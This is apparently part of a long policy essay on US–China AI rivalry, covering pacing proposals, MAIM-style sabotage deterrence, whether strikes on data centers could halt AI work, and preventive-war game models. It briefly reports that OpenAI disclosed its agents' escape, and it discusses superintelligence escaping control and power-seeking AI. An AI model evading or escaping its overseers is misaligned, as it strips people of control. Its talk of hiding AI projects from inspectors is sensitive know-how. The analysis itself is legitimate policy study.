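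Advocates of restraint answer the objection that the United States should not make concessions to its enemies by arguing that avoiding a war is in America's own interest. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory. Advocates focus on the government, even though private companies build the most advanced AI, because Washington might buy or take over what the companies develop, and because rivals may assume the companies have close links to the government even where there are few. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated the success of Google DeepMind's Go program as evidence of American state power.

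Patell and Guest find restraint most credible when a rival is worried but uncertain. It would probably fail if the rival were sure that the United States wanted to dominate it and would gain a decisive advantage. Restraint is weakest in the situation most likely to cause a war, though it could matter a great deal to a government that was close to deciding whether to attack. It also does not address the risk of losing control of AI.

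### Pacing and diplomacy in 2026

Some governments and AI companies have begun to discuss the danger of losing control of AI. CNAS reports that the American and Chinese leaders talked about AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. It recommends putting AGI on the agenda, and advises Washington to manage the tension between rivalry and coordination rather than choose one. The leaders' instruction commits neither country to any limits, but officials need a channel to negotiate limits and to explain an accident before the other side mistakes it for an attack.

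On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the letter asks the US government to support an international effort to create tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the signatories include senior executives. The signatories want the ability to slow AI down if necessary, which people can support even if they don't think a slowdown is needed yet.

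OpenAI endorsed this aim in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The company expects the world may at some point need to pace AI, and hopes to contribute to work led by the US government. Mowshowitz argues that companies and governments must prepare in advance; otherwise they will be unable to coordinate or will have to use much worse methods.

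A company that slows down alone risks losing ground to its competitors, so Amodei wants the law to bind all the leading American developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines such a law, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles. Developers would have to assess risks, allow outside testing and audits, and give evaluators inside the company the same kind of access as employees. The law would also set a "speed limit" on AI improving itself and include a provision for pacing development more generally.

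The speed limit would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help improve the next one. As Michael Parekh (2026) reports in his newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. These delays are short, but a government can enforce the speed limit on its own companies through inspectors and courts, without the risk of war that comes with international enforcement.

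The plan does not bind China. In November, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks. Such a framework could include China, but the states it was meant to restrain would still have to agree to it.

### If a state refuses

Supporters of stronger measures object that restraint offers no way to deal with a state that refuses to cooperate. Eli Lifland (2026) makes a version of this objection on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, arguing that making superintelligence safe will probably take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China would allow.

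Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. The two countries would then be in a slower race, which is less than Lifland wants but does not automatically mean war.

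Game theory partly supports the objection. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* first models the race as a prisoner's dilemma played once. The United States and China would grow most if both cooperated, but each does better by choosing sabotage whatever the other does, so both choose it. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, similarly argues that trust cannot stop the race unless states change the incentives behind it.

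Countries have more reason to cooperate when they expect to keep dealing with each other, because a country that cheats today can lose the benefits of cooperation tomorrow. Suppose cooperation is worth 3 points a year to each country, mutual sabotage is worth 1, and a country that betrays a cooperating rival gets 5 that year. If one betrayal would end cooperation for good, cooperating is the better choice as long as the relationship has at least a 50% chance of continuing each year. If a betrayal could bring a decisive advantage worth 100 points instead of 5, that chance would have to be at least about 98%.

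The case for restraint therefore depends on Mazarr's forecast that no single step can win the race. If that is right, cheating brings only modest gains, and the threat of losing trade, talks and shared safety work might keep both countries from doing it. Those incentives would be far too weak if AI could suddenly give one country dominance.

Advocates of restraint can also reply that force and world government offer no good remedy either when a major power refuses to cooperate. A small country that refused would be vulnerable to sanctions and to losing its supply of chips, so force might be unnecessary, but compelling the United States or China would mean threatening a nuclear power. This reply is persuasive if the danger is that a rival gains an advantage, since the rival's victims might survive and recover. It is weaker if the danger is loss of control. If a single escaped superintelligence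 could kill everyone, resilience would not save the countries that had been careful, and the case for restraint would depend on whether force could prevent that escape at a lower risk.

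## Whether a strike could stop AI development

An attack on an AI project can fail even if every missile hits its target. To stop AI development by force, the attacker has to find the dangerous project rather than a harmless data center, recognise the danger and strike before the developers finish the model, destroy what the project depends on, and keep the target from rebuilding somewhere harder to reach.

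Deterrence requires all this and more. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis lists seven requirements. A rival must be unable to build the dangerous AI without crossing a red line, and other states must be able to explain that line clearly and notice when someone crosses it. The state making the threat must be able and willing to carry it out. The rival must be swayed by the prospect of losses, and must expect to lose more from an attack than it would gain from superintelligence. Abecassis thinks MAIM's worst failing is its red lines. He would still like states to make threats, but much earlier, before anyone has built advanced AI.

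### Seeing the project

Satellites can find a large data center but cannot show what its chips are computing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments will watch chips, computing power and data centers because these are easy to count, even though better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data may matter just as much. His example is DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025 after spending considerably less than American companies had on their leading models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

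Poor information can lead to two opposite mistakes. American spies might see China stockpiling chips for a nationwide cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. Or they might miss a new model design that had put China ahead.

False alarms would be common even with good intelligence, because real bids for superintelligence would be rare. Suppose that 10 of 200 large foreign projects are real bids, and that analysts correctly identify 90% of each kind. They would flag nine of the real bids and 19 of the 190 harmless projects. If their government attacked every project they flagged, about two strikes in three would hit a harmless one.

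Arnold thinks China currently has the easier task. At least a dozen American companies are developing advanced models, often with very lax security. Chinese companies are probably harder to infiltrate, though many publish their models for anyone to download. Either government could also spread false information to make its project look less advanced.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that a state might hide a project underground or divide it among many sites. An unsigned reply beneath their article argues that states are fully able to watch and cripple any project that needs a vast concentration of computing power. That is probably true of today's largest sites, but it is less convincing that outsiders could learn what work is being done inside them.

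Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to admit inspectors, and that inspections will eventually fill this gap. Abecassis finds this reasoning circular, because a threat to punish an activity is empty if nobody can detect it, and under this plan nobody could detect it until the threat had already worked. A state could avoid this problem by threatening things unrelated to dangerous AI, but he warns that rivals would resist this as blackmail.

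He proposes drawing the line at something outsiders can see, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. This is the best answer to the observability problem, though it would also hold back much harmless AI. Governments could plausibly enforce a limit on the size of data centers by watching from outside, but they could not use the same method to enforce a limit on what a model can do.

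### Recognising the moment to act

AI improves gradually, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney warn of "salami slicing", in which a state moves towards superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify a strike.

The MIRI essay explains why drawing the line at a dangerous ability doesn't solve this. Useful and dangerous abilities tend to improve together, so a model built to be the best programmer will probably also be better at AI research. Developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding security flaws in software. They can also make a finished model more capable through further training or better tools. A foreign intelligence service would know less than the developers and would have to reach its judgment sooner.

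Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence recursion, or fully automated AI research, is a clear enough line. Abecassis replies that waiting for it would leave almost no room for error, since recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put this at months or years, and that inspections could support an earlier line if those projections proved wrong. Even a slow recursion might have no obvious beginning, because AI agents already do part of the research and companies could remove the remaining people gradually.

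Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs exact thresholds. Many laws depend on vague words such as "reasonable", and people still obey them. They accept, however, that "AGI" would be too vague a threshold to work. Delaney gives a military example in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. NATO has never announced exactly which incursions would lead it to shoot down a Russian aircraft, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never shoot one down.

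These examples show that a vague threat can make a rival cautious, but they don't help a government decide when to attack if the threat fails. It must either act on weak evidence or risk waiting until the rival has already succeeded. Delaney points out that China might notice too late that the United States was pulling ahead if AI improved very fast, but that if it improved slowly, neither country might ever gain a decisive advantage, and China would have no reason to attack.

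Even if China's spies learned exactly what an American company was building, Beijing could still misjudge what would follow. Delaney observes that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. He estimates a roughly 70% chance that China would come to expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence.

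The end of training is a fairly firm deadline for a strike, because the finished model is a set of files that its owners can copy to other sites. A later attack may destroy the building where the model was trained without destroying the model.

### Destroying what matters

A project's researchers can survive an attack, as can the model's files. The researchers still know how they built the model, and they may work hundreds of miles from the chips. Even an attack in the middle of a training run may set the developers back only a little, because they save copies of the model during training and can resume from the last good one.

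Abecassis doubts that either cyberattacks or conventional weapons would reach enough of a country's AI hardware. Different organisations run the hardware, and its design varies, so defenders could limit the damage once they noticed an attack. In the war games he has watched, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, players acting for the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides carried on more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which cyberwar or even missile strikes halted AI development, though he admits this is a small sample.

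Cyberattacks might also do too little damage to stop AI development. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that few cyberattacks have had a severe effect, even in wars involving states with strong cyber forces. A leading AI project might use large numbers of AIs to repair its own software. If this made covert sabotage impossible, rivals could threaten only missile strikes, the most dangerous version of MAIM.

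Alongside the objections to deterrence, Delaney sets out a reply its supporters can make, which is that AI is still centralised and would be expensive to disperse or fortify. Delaney adds that an attacker might do harm merely by claiming to have tampered with a model, because the owner's armed forces could then hesitate to trust it. These are good reasons to expect sabotage to hurt a project, but they don't show that it would end one. Delaney suggests that a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could set a country's AI back by years, mainly by wrecking electronics and the power grid, but this would not be a limited strike.

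AI computing power is also only partly concentrated. Simultaneous strikes in several countries that destroyed all 86 sites Epoch AI examined in September 2026 would have left more than half of the world's AI computing power intact.

### Keeping the target from rebuilding

Wildeford and Delaney argue that a country could rebuild its data centers or move the work to other sites. The length of the delay depends heavily on how fast the country is adding chips. Suppose its stock of chips doubles every year, and an attack destroys 90% of it without interrupting the supply of new chips. The country would have as many chips as before in about 11 months. It would reach double the original number only about six months later than without the attack.

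Recovery might be slower in practice, since investors and insurers could refuse to back data centers that an enemy had already bombed. Sanctions could also cut off the supply of chips to a country that imports them. If these obstacles didn't prevent rebuilding, the attacker would have to keep striking new data centers as they opened, which would turn a single strike into a war.

Over time, AI development may stop depending on facilities that a strike could destroy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI advances partly through better algorithms and hardware, neither of which requires huge clusters of chips in known places. Distributed training, which splits a training run among separate sites, is also improving. They expect developers will eventually be able to surpass today's best AI without a large data center. They think deterrence could slow AI development but is unlikely to stop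 it permanently.

A simple calculation shows how soon this could matter. Suppose that some capability now takes a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and that better algorithms divide the computation needed by *r* each year. A run of 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the size, would be enough after

*t* = ln 100 / ln *r* years.

If the computation needed falls threefold a year, this takes about 4.2 years. That rate is only an assumption, and the estimate depends heavily on it.

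| Yearly fall in computation needed | Years from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP | A situation that might produce this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 25 | A research ban stops most progress |
| 1.7-fold | 8.4 | A research ban halves the pace |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | Research continues at the assumed rate |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | AI greatly speeds up the research |

The smaller run would be far easier to hide. The MIRI drafters estimate that roughly 100 H100 chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in four months, while 10^26 FLOP would take nearly 10,000 chips in the same time. At the assumed rate, a project could shrink in a little over four years from a site that inspectors would probably find easily to one they would struggle to find.

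This may exaggerate the problem. Researchers test their ideas by training models, so a country that had lost its clusters would probably discover improvements more slowly. Some improvements may also help only very large training runs. Better chips, however, would make the problem worse. If chips became 40% faster and algorithms improved threefold each year, the number of chips needed would fall a hundredfold in about 3.2 years.

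A research ban like the one in MIRI's draft could keep the targets large for longer. Halving the pace of progress would double the time to 8.4 years, and a nearly complete ban might stretch it to decades. But much of this research requires far fewer chips than training a leading model, and nobody can withdraw methods already published. A country that had just been bombed would also be little inclined to obey the ban. Supporters of airstrikes who want more than a few years of delay therefore need a ban on research too, which would be harder to police than a ban on large data centers.

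The fall in the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model matters most to people who fear losing control of AI, since a hundred hidden chips might one day be enough to cause the disaster. It matters less to a government that fears being dominated, because whoever trained a model on those chips would still be competing with states that had the same algorithms and far more hardware.

A short delay would matter more to the race between countries than to safety. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States, so a strike that set the United States back by six months could erase its lead. That delay would do little for safety if solving the problem takes anything like the 30 years that Yudkowsky guessed. A government that mainly wants to avoid coming second could therefore be tempted to attack even if doing so would make no one safer.

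Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some value in delay, because researchers and governments could use the time to prepare. But they suspect that rivals trying to deter each other would train their AI to outmanoeuvre an enemy, which might make the AI more inclined to seek power. They leave open whether deterrence would make AI safer overall.

Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will come to expect to be disempowered. If it does, he estimates a 60% chance that it would attack and delay American AI by at least six months, his threshold for success. He gives a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. The chance of the whole sequence is therefore about 25%. These figures are one analyst's guesses, and they depend on political resolve as well as on whether sabotage works.

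### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

States have bombed and sabotaged one another's nuclear programmes several times. In 1981 Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, a possible source of plutonium. It is unclear how much this delayed an Iraqi bomb, because French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching the reactor, and it might never have supplied plutonium for one.

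After the raid, Iraq put far more effort into a secret weapons programme. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used Iraqi sources, goes further and concludes that no covert programme existed until the raid set one off. The raid also forced Iraq to take a slower route to a bomb, enriching uranium. But a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build one, and only the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme. The raid destroyed the reactor but probably made the longer-term danger worse.

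Stuxnet, the worm used against Iran's centrifuges, was less effective than its fame suggests. According to the MIRI essay, it damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. American officials believed the wider sabotage campaign had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. Outside experts were more doubtful, because Iran replaced the broken machines and its output of enriched uranium kept rising.

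The bombing of Iran in June 2025 was much heavier. Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged all but one of the country's enrichment plants in 12 days, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). An early American intelligence assessment, which leaked within days, estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months. The Pentagon soon claimed the delay was one to two years.

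However long the delay, the attackers and everyone else now know less about what remains. Iran has not let International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. NEWSru.co.il's *МАГАТЭ не знает, где находятся более 400 кг обогащенного урана в Иране* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still had no reliable information on where more than 400 kg of enriched uranium was.

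Iran declared the remaining enrichment plant, at Isfahan, to the agency on June 12, 2025, the day before the bombing began, and inspectors have never seen it. The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant* quotes the agency as saying it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. The bombing destroyed much equipment and made it much harder to tell whether Iran was rebuilding.

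Israel's 2007 bombing of a suspected reactor in Syria supports the case for force, because Syria never rebuilt it. Syria had relied on North Korean help, whereas Iran could make its own centrifuges. The effects of a strike on AI might likewise last longest in a small country that had to import its chips. The United States and China have their own engineers and large AI industries, so they look more like Iran, and their nuclear weapons give them added protection.

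A strike could stop AI development more easily than uranium enrichment in some ways and less easily in others. The largest AI campuses are easier to spot than a centrifuge hall in a tunnel, and training a leading model takes an enormous amount of equipment. But a company can copy a trained model in hours, which no one can do with enriched uranium. Chips also have so many ordinary uses that a country can buy replacements without revealing what it wants them for.

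### The attacks on Amazon's data centers

In March 2026, Iran attacked Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with drones. The drones damaged buildings and cut off power, and in some places the water used to fight the fires caused more damage, according to a company statement quoted by Fortune (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American armed forces.

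Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon immediately warned of a slow recovery. In mid-September, Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones or only in Bahrain, where its cloud region was effectively offline. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reported that the damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones, which was more than Amazon had designed its services to withstand.

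Most customers had nevertheless resumed their work elsewhere, using backups or copying data they could still reach. Amazon was replacing the damaged equipment and had committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, mostly for new infrastructure, according to Haranas (2026) in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Iran had disabled several buildings for at least half a year, with little effect on the company's worldwide capacity.

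A large training run would be harder to move than a bank's website, because it needs thousands of chips that can work closely together. Spare chips are scarce, as one of Amazon's business partners told Haranas. A developer with only one suitable site might therefore lose many months, while a developer with several could interrupt less important work and continue the run from a saved copy. We can't tell from the Gulf attacks which outcome is more likely, because the sites provided cloud services.

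Strikes have already pushed governments toward targets that are harder to hit. The UAE is considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Heat and size would make these difficult to build, but a government whose data centers have burned may decide they are worth the expense. Iran seems to have made a similar choice at Isfahan, where diplomats believe the uninspected enrichment plant lies in a network of tunnels.

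## Whether a strike would start a great-power war

Most of the leading AI projects are in the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons, unlike Iraq, Syria and Iran when other countries bombed their nuclear sites. A government considering an attack on either country to delay an AI project by months or years has to decide whether the delay is worth risking war with a nuclear power.

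### Why a coming shift in power can cause a war

War is so destructive that both sides could usually do better by agreeing in advance to whatever settlement the fighting would have produced. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which a declining state knows that nobody can hold a rising rival to its promises once that rival is strong.

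Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that this problem causes wars when shifts in power are large and rapid. A state that rises slowly can make enough concessions along the way to keep its rival content, but if it rises suddenly, the rival may stand to lose more than any concessions could make up for in the time left. According to Game Theory 101's *Preventive War*, a declining state attacks when it prefers a destructive war on good terms now to a peaceful settlement on bad terms later.

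A simple model shows how strong this pressure could be with superintelligence. Two states dispute a stake worth 1 a year, anything from an island to their independence. The declining state has a chance *p* of winning a war now and keeping the whole stake for good. Fighting causes it losses of *c* a year from then on, measured as a share of the stake. It values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before. If it doesn't fight, its rival will have superintelligence in a year and take the whole stake.

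War is then worth (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *d*) in total. Peace is worth at most 1, because the best offer the rival can make is the whole stake for the one year that remains. The state therefore fights, whatever its rival offers, if

*p* − *c* > 1 − *d*.

With *p* at 0.5 and *d* at 0.9, the government fights only if *c* is below 0.4, so it would accept an even-odds war that cost it less than 40% of the stake every year. A government that cared less about the future would be less willing to fight. With *d* at 0.6 and *p* still at 0.5, it would fight only if *c* were below 0.1.

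Nuclear weapons greatly increase *c*. If a strike were certain to bring nuclear war, *c* could exceed the whole stake, and fighting would never be worthwhile. But a leader considering a limited strike faces only a chance of nuclear war. Suppose *c* is 0.05 a year for the strike alone, and a nuclear war would be as bad as losing the stake. With the same *p* and *d*, the state would strike if it put the chance of nuclear war below 35%. If a nuclear war were ten times as bad as losing the stake, the limit would be 3.5%. Leaders who expect a rival's superintelligence to destroy their country may consider nuclear war about as bad, and so accept a very high risk of it.

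Doubt about AI's power has the opposite effect. Suppose the declining state is unsure whether its rival's AI will be decisive, and expects to keep half the stake if it isn't.

| Chance that the rival's AI takes everything | The state fights if the yearly cost of war is below |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.175 |
| 20% | 0.04 |
| 11% or less | It never fights |

The model also assumes that winning ends the rival's project for good. If winning secured the stake for only two years before the rival finished its project, even a war without losses would be worse than the best available peace. Since a strike on a large country would probably only delay its AI, this is a strong argument against attacking. The argument is weaker if the attacker expects to use the delay to build its own superintelligence.

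### How much AI would change the balance of power

Thirty years after his article on the causes of war, Fearon wrote in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that he doubts AGI would shift power enough to justify a war. A country with AGI might have a far larger economy and better weapons than its rivals, but it couldn't safely invade one that had nuclear weapons. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion.

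To escape nuclear retaliation, a state would have to destroy all its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stop every one of them from arriving. Destroying them would mean finding submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles, then hitting them all in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. A cyberattack on the enemy's command systems would probably disable them only temporarily. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop every weapon, because an enemy could smuggle bombs into cities. Fearon accepts that AGI could still cause trouble by prompting an arms race. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, seems to be partly a response to American missile defences.

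The political scientist Alex Weisiger reaches a similar conclusion about conventional war in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). He argues that an AGI might find the best risky plan of attack, but the plan could still fail. Germany conquered France in 1940 by deceiving the Allies about where its main attack would come. Had they realised sooner, they might have cut off and surrounded the German army. New weapons also provoke countermeasures, as drones in Ukraine have led to jamming and protective nets. Weisiger adds that military victory does not guarantee political control, which the United States failed to establish in Afghanistan and Iraq. He thinks preventive conflict over AGI should be unlikely if policymakers agree with him.

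These arguments are persuasive about AI that works like a very fast, clever general staff. They are weaker for superintelligence, because nobody can list everything it might invent. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people trying to work out whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

Fearon replies that a useful discussion of policy is hardly possible if superintelligence can do anything that physics permits. On that assumption, he writes, the only rational course would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because no safeguards would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with it. Fearon means this as a warning against unlimited speculation, but Yudkowsky proposes something close to the policy Fearon describes. Yudkowsky's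 reason is different, since he expects superintelligence to escape everyone's control.

Even if Fearon and Weisiger are right, a government that disagrees with them might start a war. Karl Mueller of RAND, in another chapter of the collection, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for peace than AGI's actual capabilities. Miles Brundage warns that a government may feel compelled to strike first if it thinks a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

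Sarah Kreps sees the greatest danger in a long period when nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI. She argues that a faster, more open race could be safer because it would give all sides similar expectations. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it tempts companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on what everybody learns. A worried rival would calm down if clear evidence showed that AGI was less powerful than feared, but would have a stronger reason to attack if it showed that AGI was decisive.

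### Attacking to keep a monopoly

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash analysed three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND released as a working paper in May 2025, and concluded that war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms (Burdette and Demelash, 2025). But they thought a state was more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

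Their framework, as quoted by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in his newsletter *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), has four variables: the character of the expected shift in power, how well different preventive strategies would work, what those strategies would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes a rival making excessive demands once it is stronger.

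The simple model suggests one explanation for the finding about monopolies, which is surprising because a state without AGI would seem to have more to lose. Suppose a state without AGI has a 30% chance of winning and expects to lose everything if it waits. With *d* at 0.9, it fights if the war costs less than 0.2 a year. A state with AGI that has an 80% chance of winning, and expects its rival to catch up and take half the stake, would accept a slightly higher cost, up to 0.25 a year.

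The two limits are close, but the state with AGI could probably fight with smaller losses, because AGI might help it attack and defend itself. It would also know what AGI could do, while its rival would have to guess. These figures are invented, and a small change in them could reverse the result.

The nearest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949. The United States did not go to war to keep it, although Bertrand Russell publicly urged the West to threaten war. This fits the finding that war is unlikely. But it is only one case, and leaders who believed that AGI would give them permanent dominance might be more tempted to go to war.

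The later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both main findings but changes the wording of the second. The working paper compared how likely "preventive war" was in the two situations, while the later version compares "preventive attacks". An attack need not lead to a war, so the finding that war is unlikely doesn't mean that attacks are. For example, a state with AGI might sabotage a rival's data centers every few months without either side sending in its army.

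This helps explain why Delaney sounds much more worried. His guesses imply a 42% chance of a successful Chinese attack on American AI, but he counts covert sabotage and assumes that an American monopoly is already in prospect.

Burdette and Demelash think attacks are most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. Such leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they feared destruction by their enemies and thought they could use force without starting a general war. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, countries that are behind will have less reason to panic. The later version of the study also recommends dispersing and hardening data centers, as Mazarr does, to make an attack less worthwhile.

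Clark sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments about AI. Telling leaders how powerful it may become could make them more willing to attack, but saying nothing would leave them unprepared. The dilemma is real, but keeping leaders ignorant would not reliably preserve peace. They would eventually notice what AI could do, possibly during a crisis, and by then they would have no time to agree on limits or build safer data centers.

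### What the game models add

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), by another group at RAND, models a race between two countries that cannot attack each other. Each chooses between a baseline strategy and a faster one that neglects safety, and the model assumes that exactly one of them will build AGI. Both are more likely to choose speed when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. When the risks are greater, they may still race, but an agreement to slow down is easier to sustain.

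In Philip Root's game models for RAND, the countries can sabotage each other, and in the simplest version both do. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Each addition makes the competition fiercer and less stable.

Repeated rounds usually encourage cooperation. They don't here, possibly because an advantage won in one round can carry over to the next, until the leader no longer needs its rival's goodwill.

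Fear of a pre-emptive strike can also lead to war. If striking first is much better than being struck, a government may attack only because it expects to be attacked. Its rival knows this, and so has a reason to attack even sooner.

In a final version, Root includes dangers that build up as both countries advance, such as misuse of AI or a system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. These shared dangers could give the two countries a reason to cooperate.

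The usual case for an American race to superintelligence assumes that superintelligence would provide a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that these assumptions are also reasons not to race, mainly because a race would endanger both America and China. If superintelligence is decisive, China has good reason to attack before America gets it. A race would also increase the risk of losing control of the AI and would threaten liberal democracy.

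They describe the situation as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to.

For example, suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country, attacking is worth 2 whatever the other does, and holding back while the other attacks is worth 0. A country should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will attack is below one in three. Inspections and frequent talks could keep its estimate below that level, but a false rumour could push it higher.

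Which model fits better depends partly on what leaders fear. A government that expects to control its superintelligence could gain enormously by betraying its rival, which is closer to the prisoner's dilemma, but one that expects to lose control gains little by finishing first. Persuading leaders that superintelligence might escape control could therefore make them more willing to cooperate, though persuading them that it would be powerful might make them more willing to attack.

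### From sabotage to war

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticised MAIM in March 2025. Their main objection, as Mazarr later summarised it, is that the threat isn't credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and intelligence about a rival's progress wouldn't be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

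These objections support different conclusions. If neither country can carry out a crippling attack, MAIM may be more useless than dangerous. It becomes dangerous if a government overestimates what an attack can achieve, or begins with a small attack and then feels unable to stop.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race itself causes the instability, and that an agreed escalation ladder would reduce it. But such a ladder keeps the peace only if both sides agree on the current level of escalation.

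In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller explains why the target might have trouble deterring limited attacks. Nuclear weapons probably discourage a large bombing campaign, and crippling America's extensive AI industry would take more than a few small strikes. But an attack below some level of damage would carry little or no risk of nuclear retaliation. Nobody can be sure in advance what that level is, perhaps not even the leaders who would have to respond.

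The threat of retaliation in kind may not deter a country that is losing the AI race. Mueller compares such a country to a chess player who gladly gives up a rook to take the opponent's queen. It might accept the loss of its own AI projects if it could destroy the leader's. To deter it, the leader would have to threaten something that mattered more, such as its power grid or armed forces. Carrying out that threat would be more likely to start a war, so the weaker country might not believe it.

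Some attacks are also so cheap that stronger defences may not discourage them. An army that expects to fail will usually stay at home because an invasion is expensive, but a team of hackers can fail many times and keep trying. If the hackers conceal who they are, the target may not know whom to punish.

Mueller points out that attacks small enough to conceal will often do limited damage. A larger attack might achieve more, but it would be easy to trace. An attacker could instead try many small attacks, but each would be another chance for discovery, and the victim might eventually respond to all of them at once.

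Trying to strengthen deterrence can make an attack deadlier. Mueller notes that a state can make its threats more believable by placing likely targets near civilians, since an attacker would then expect a harsher response. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang advise the opposite, which is to build data centers far from cities.

Mueller sees strong historical evidence that wars don't begin by accident, so small attacks would grow into a war only if someone decided at each step to continue. Fearon describes a serious crisis between nuclear powers as an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win, even with a weaker army. If both governments believed that superintelligence would decide their survival, both would have reason to accept a very high risk.

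### Why leaders might hold back, and when they might not

Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that fear of AI would lead to preventive war. Superintelligence does not yet exist, so leaders have no experience of it and may dismiss it as science fiction. They may also conclude that an attack could not eliminate a rival's AI programme. It is hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power to stop work that looks harmless.

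Leaders who think superintelligence is a fantasy are less likely to go to war over it, but they will also do too little to prevent AI from escaping control. Their disbelief may not last, because governments will find it harder to dismiss further advances as AI becomes more capable.

China may have its own reasons not to strike. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let American companies build AGI first, steal what it could, and then put the technology to better use. Destroying American laboratories would make little sense under that strategy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

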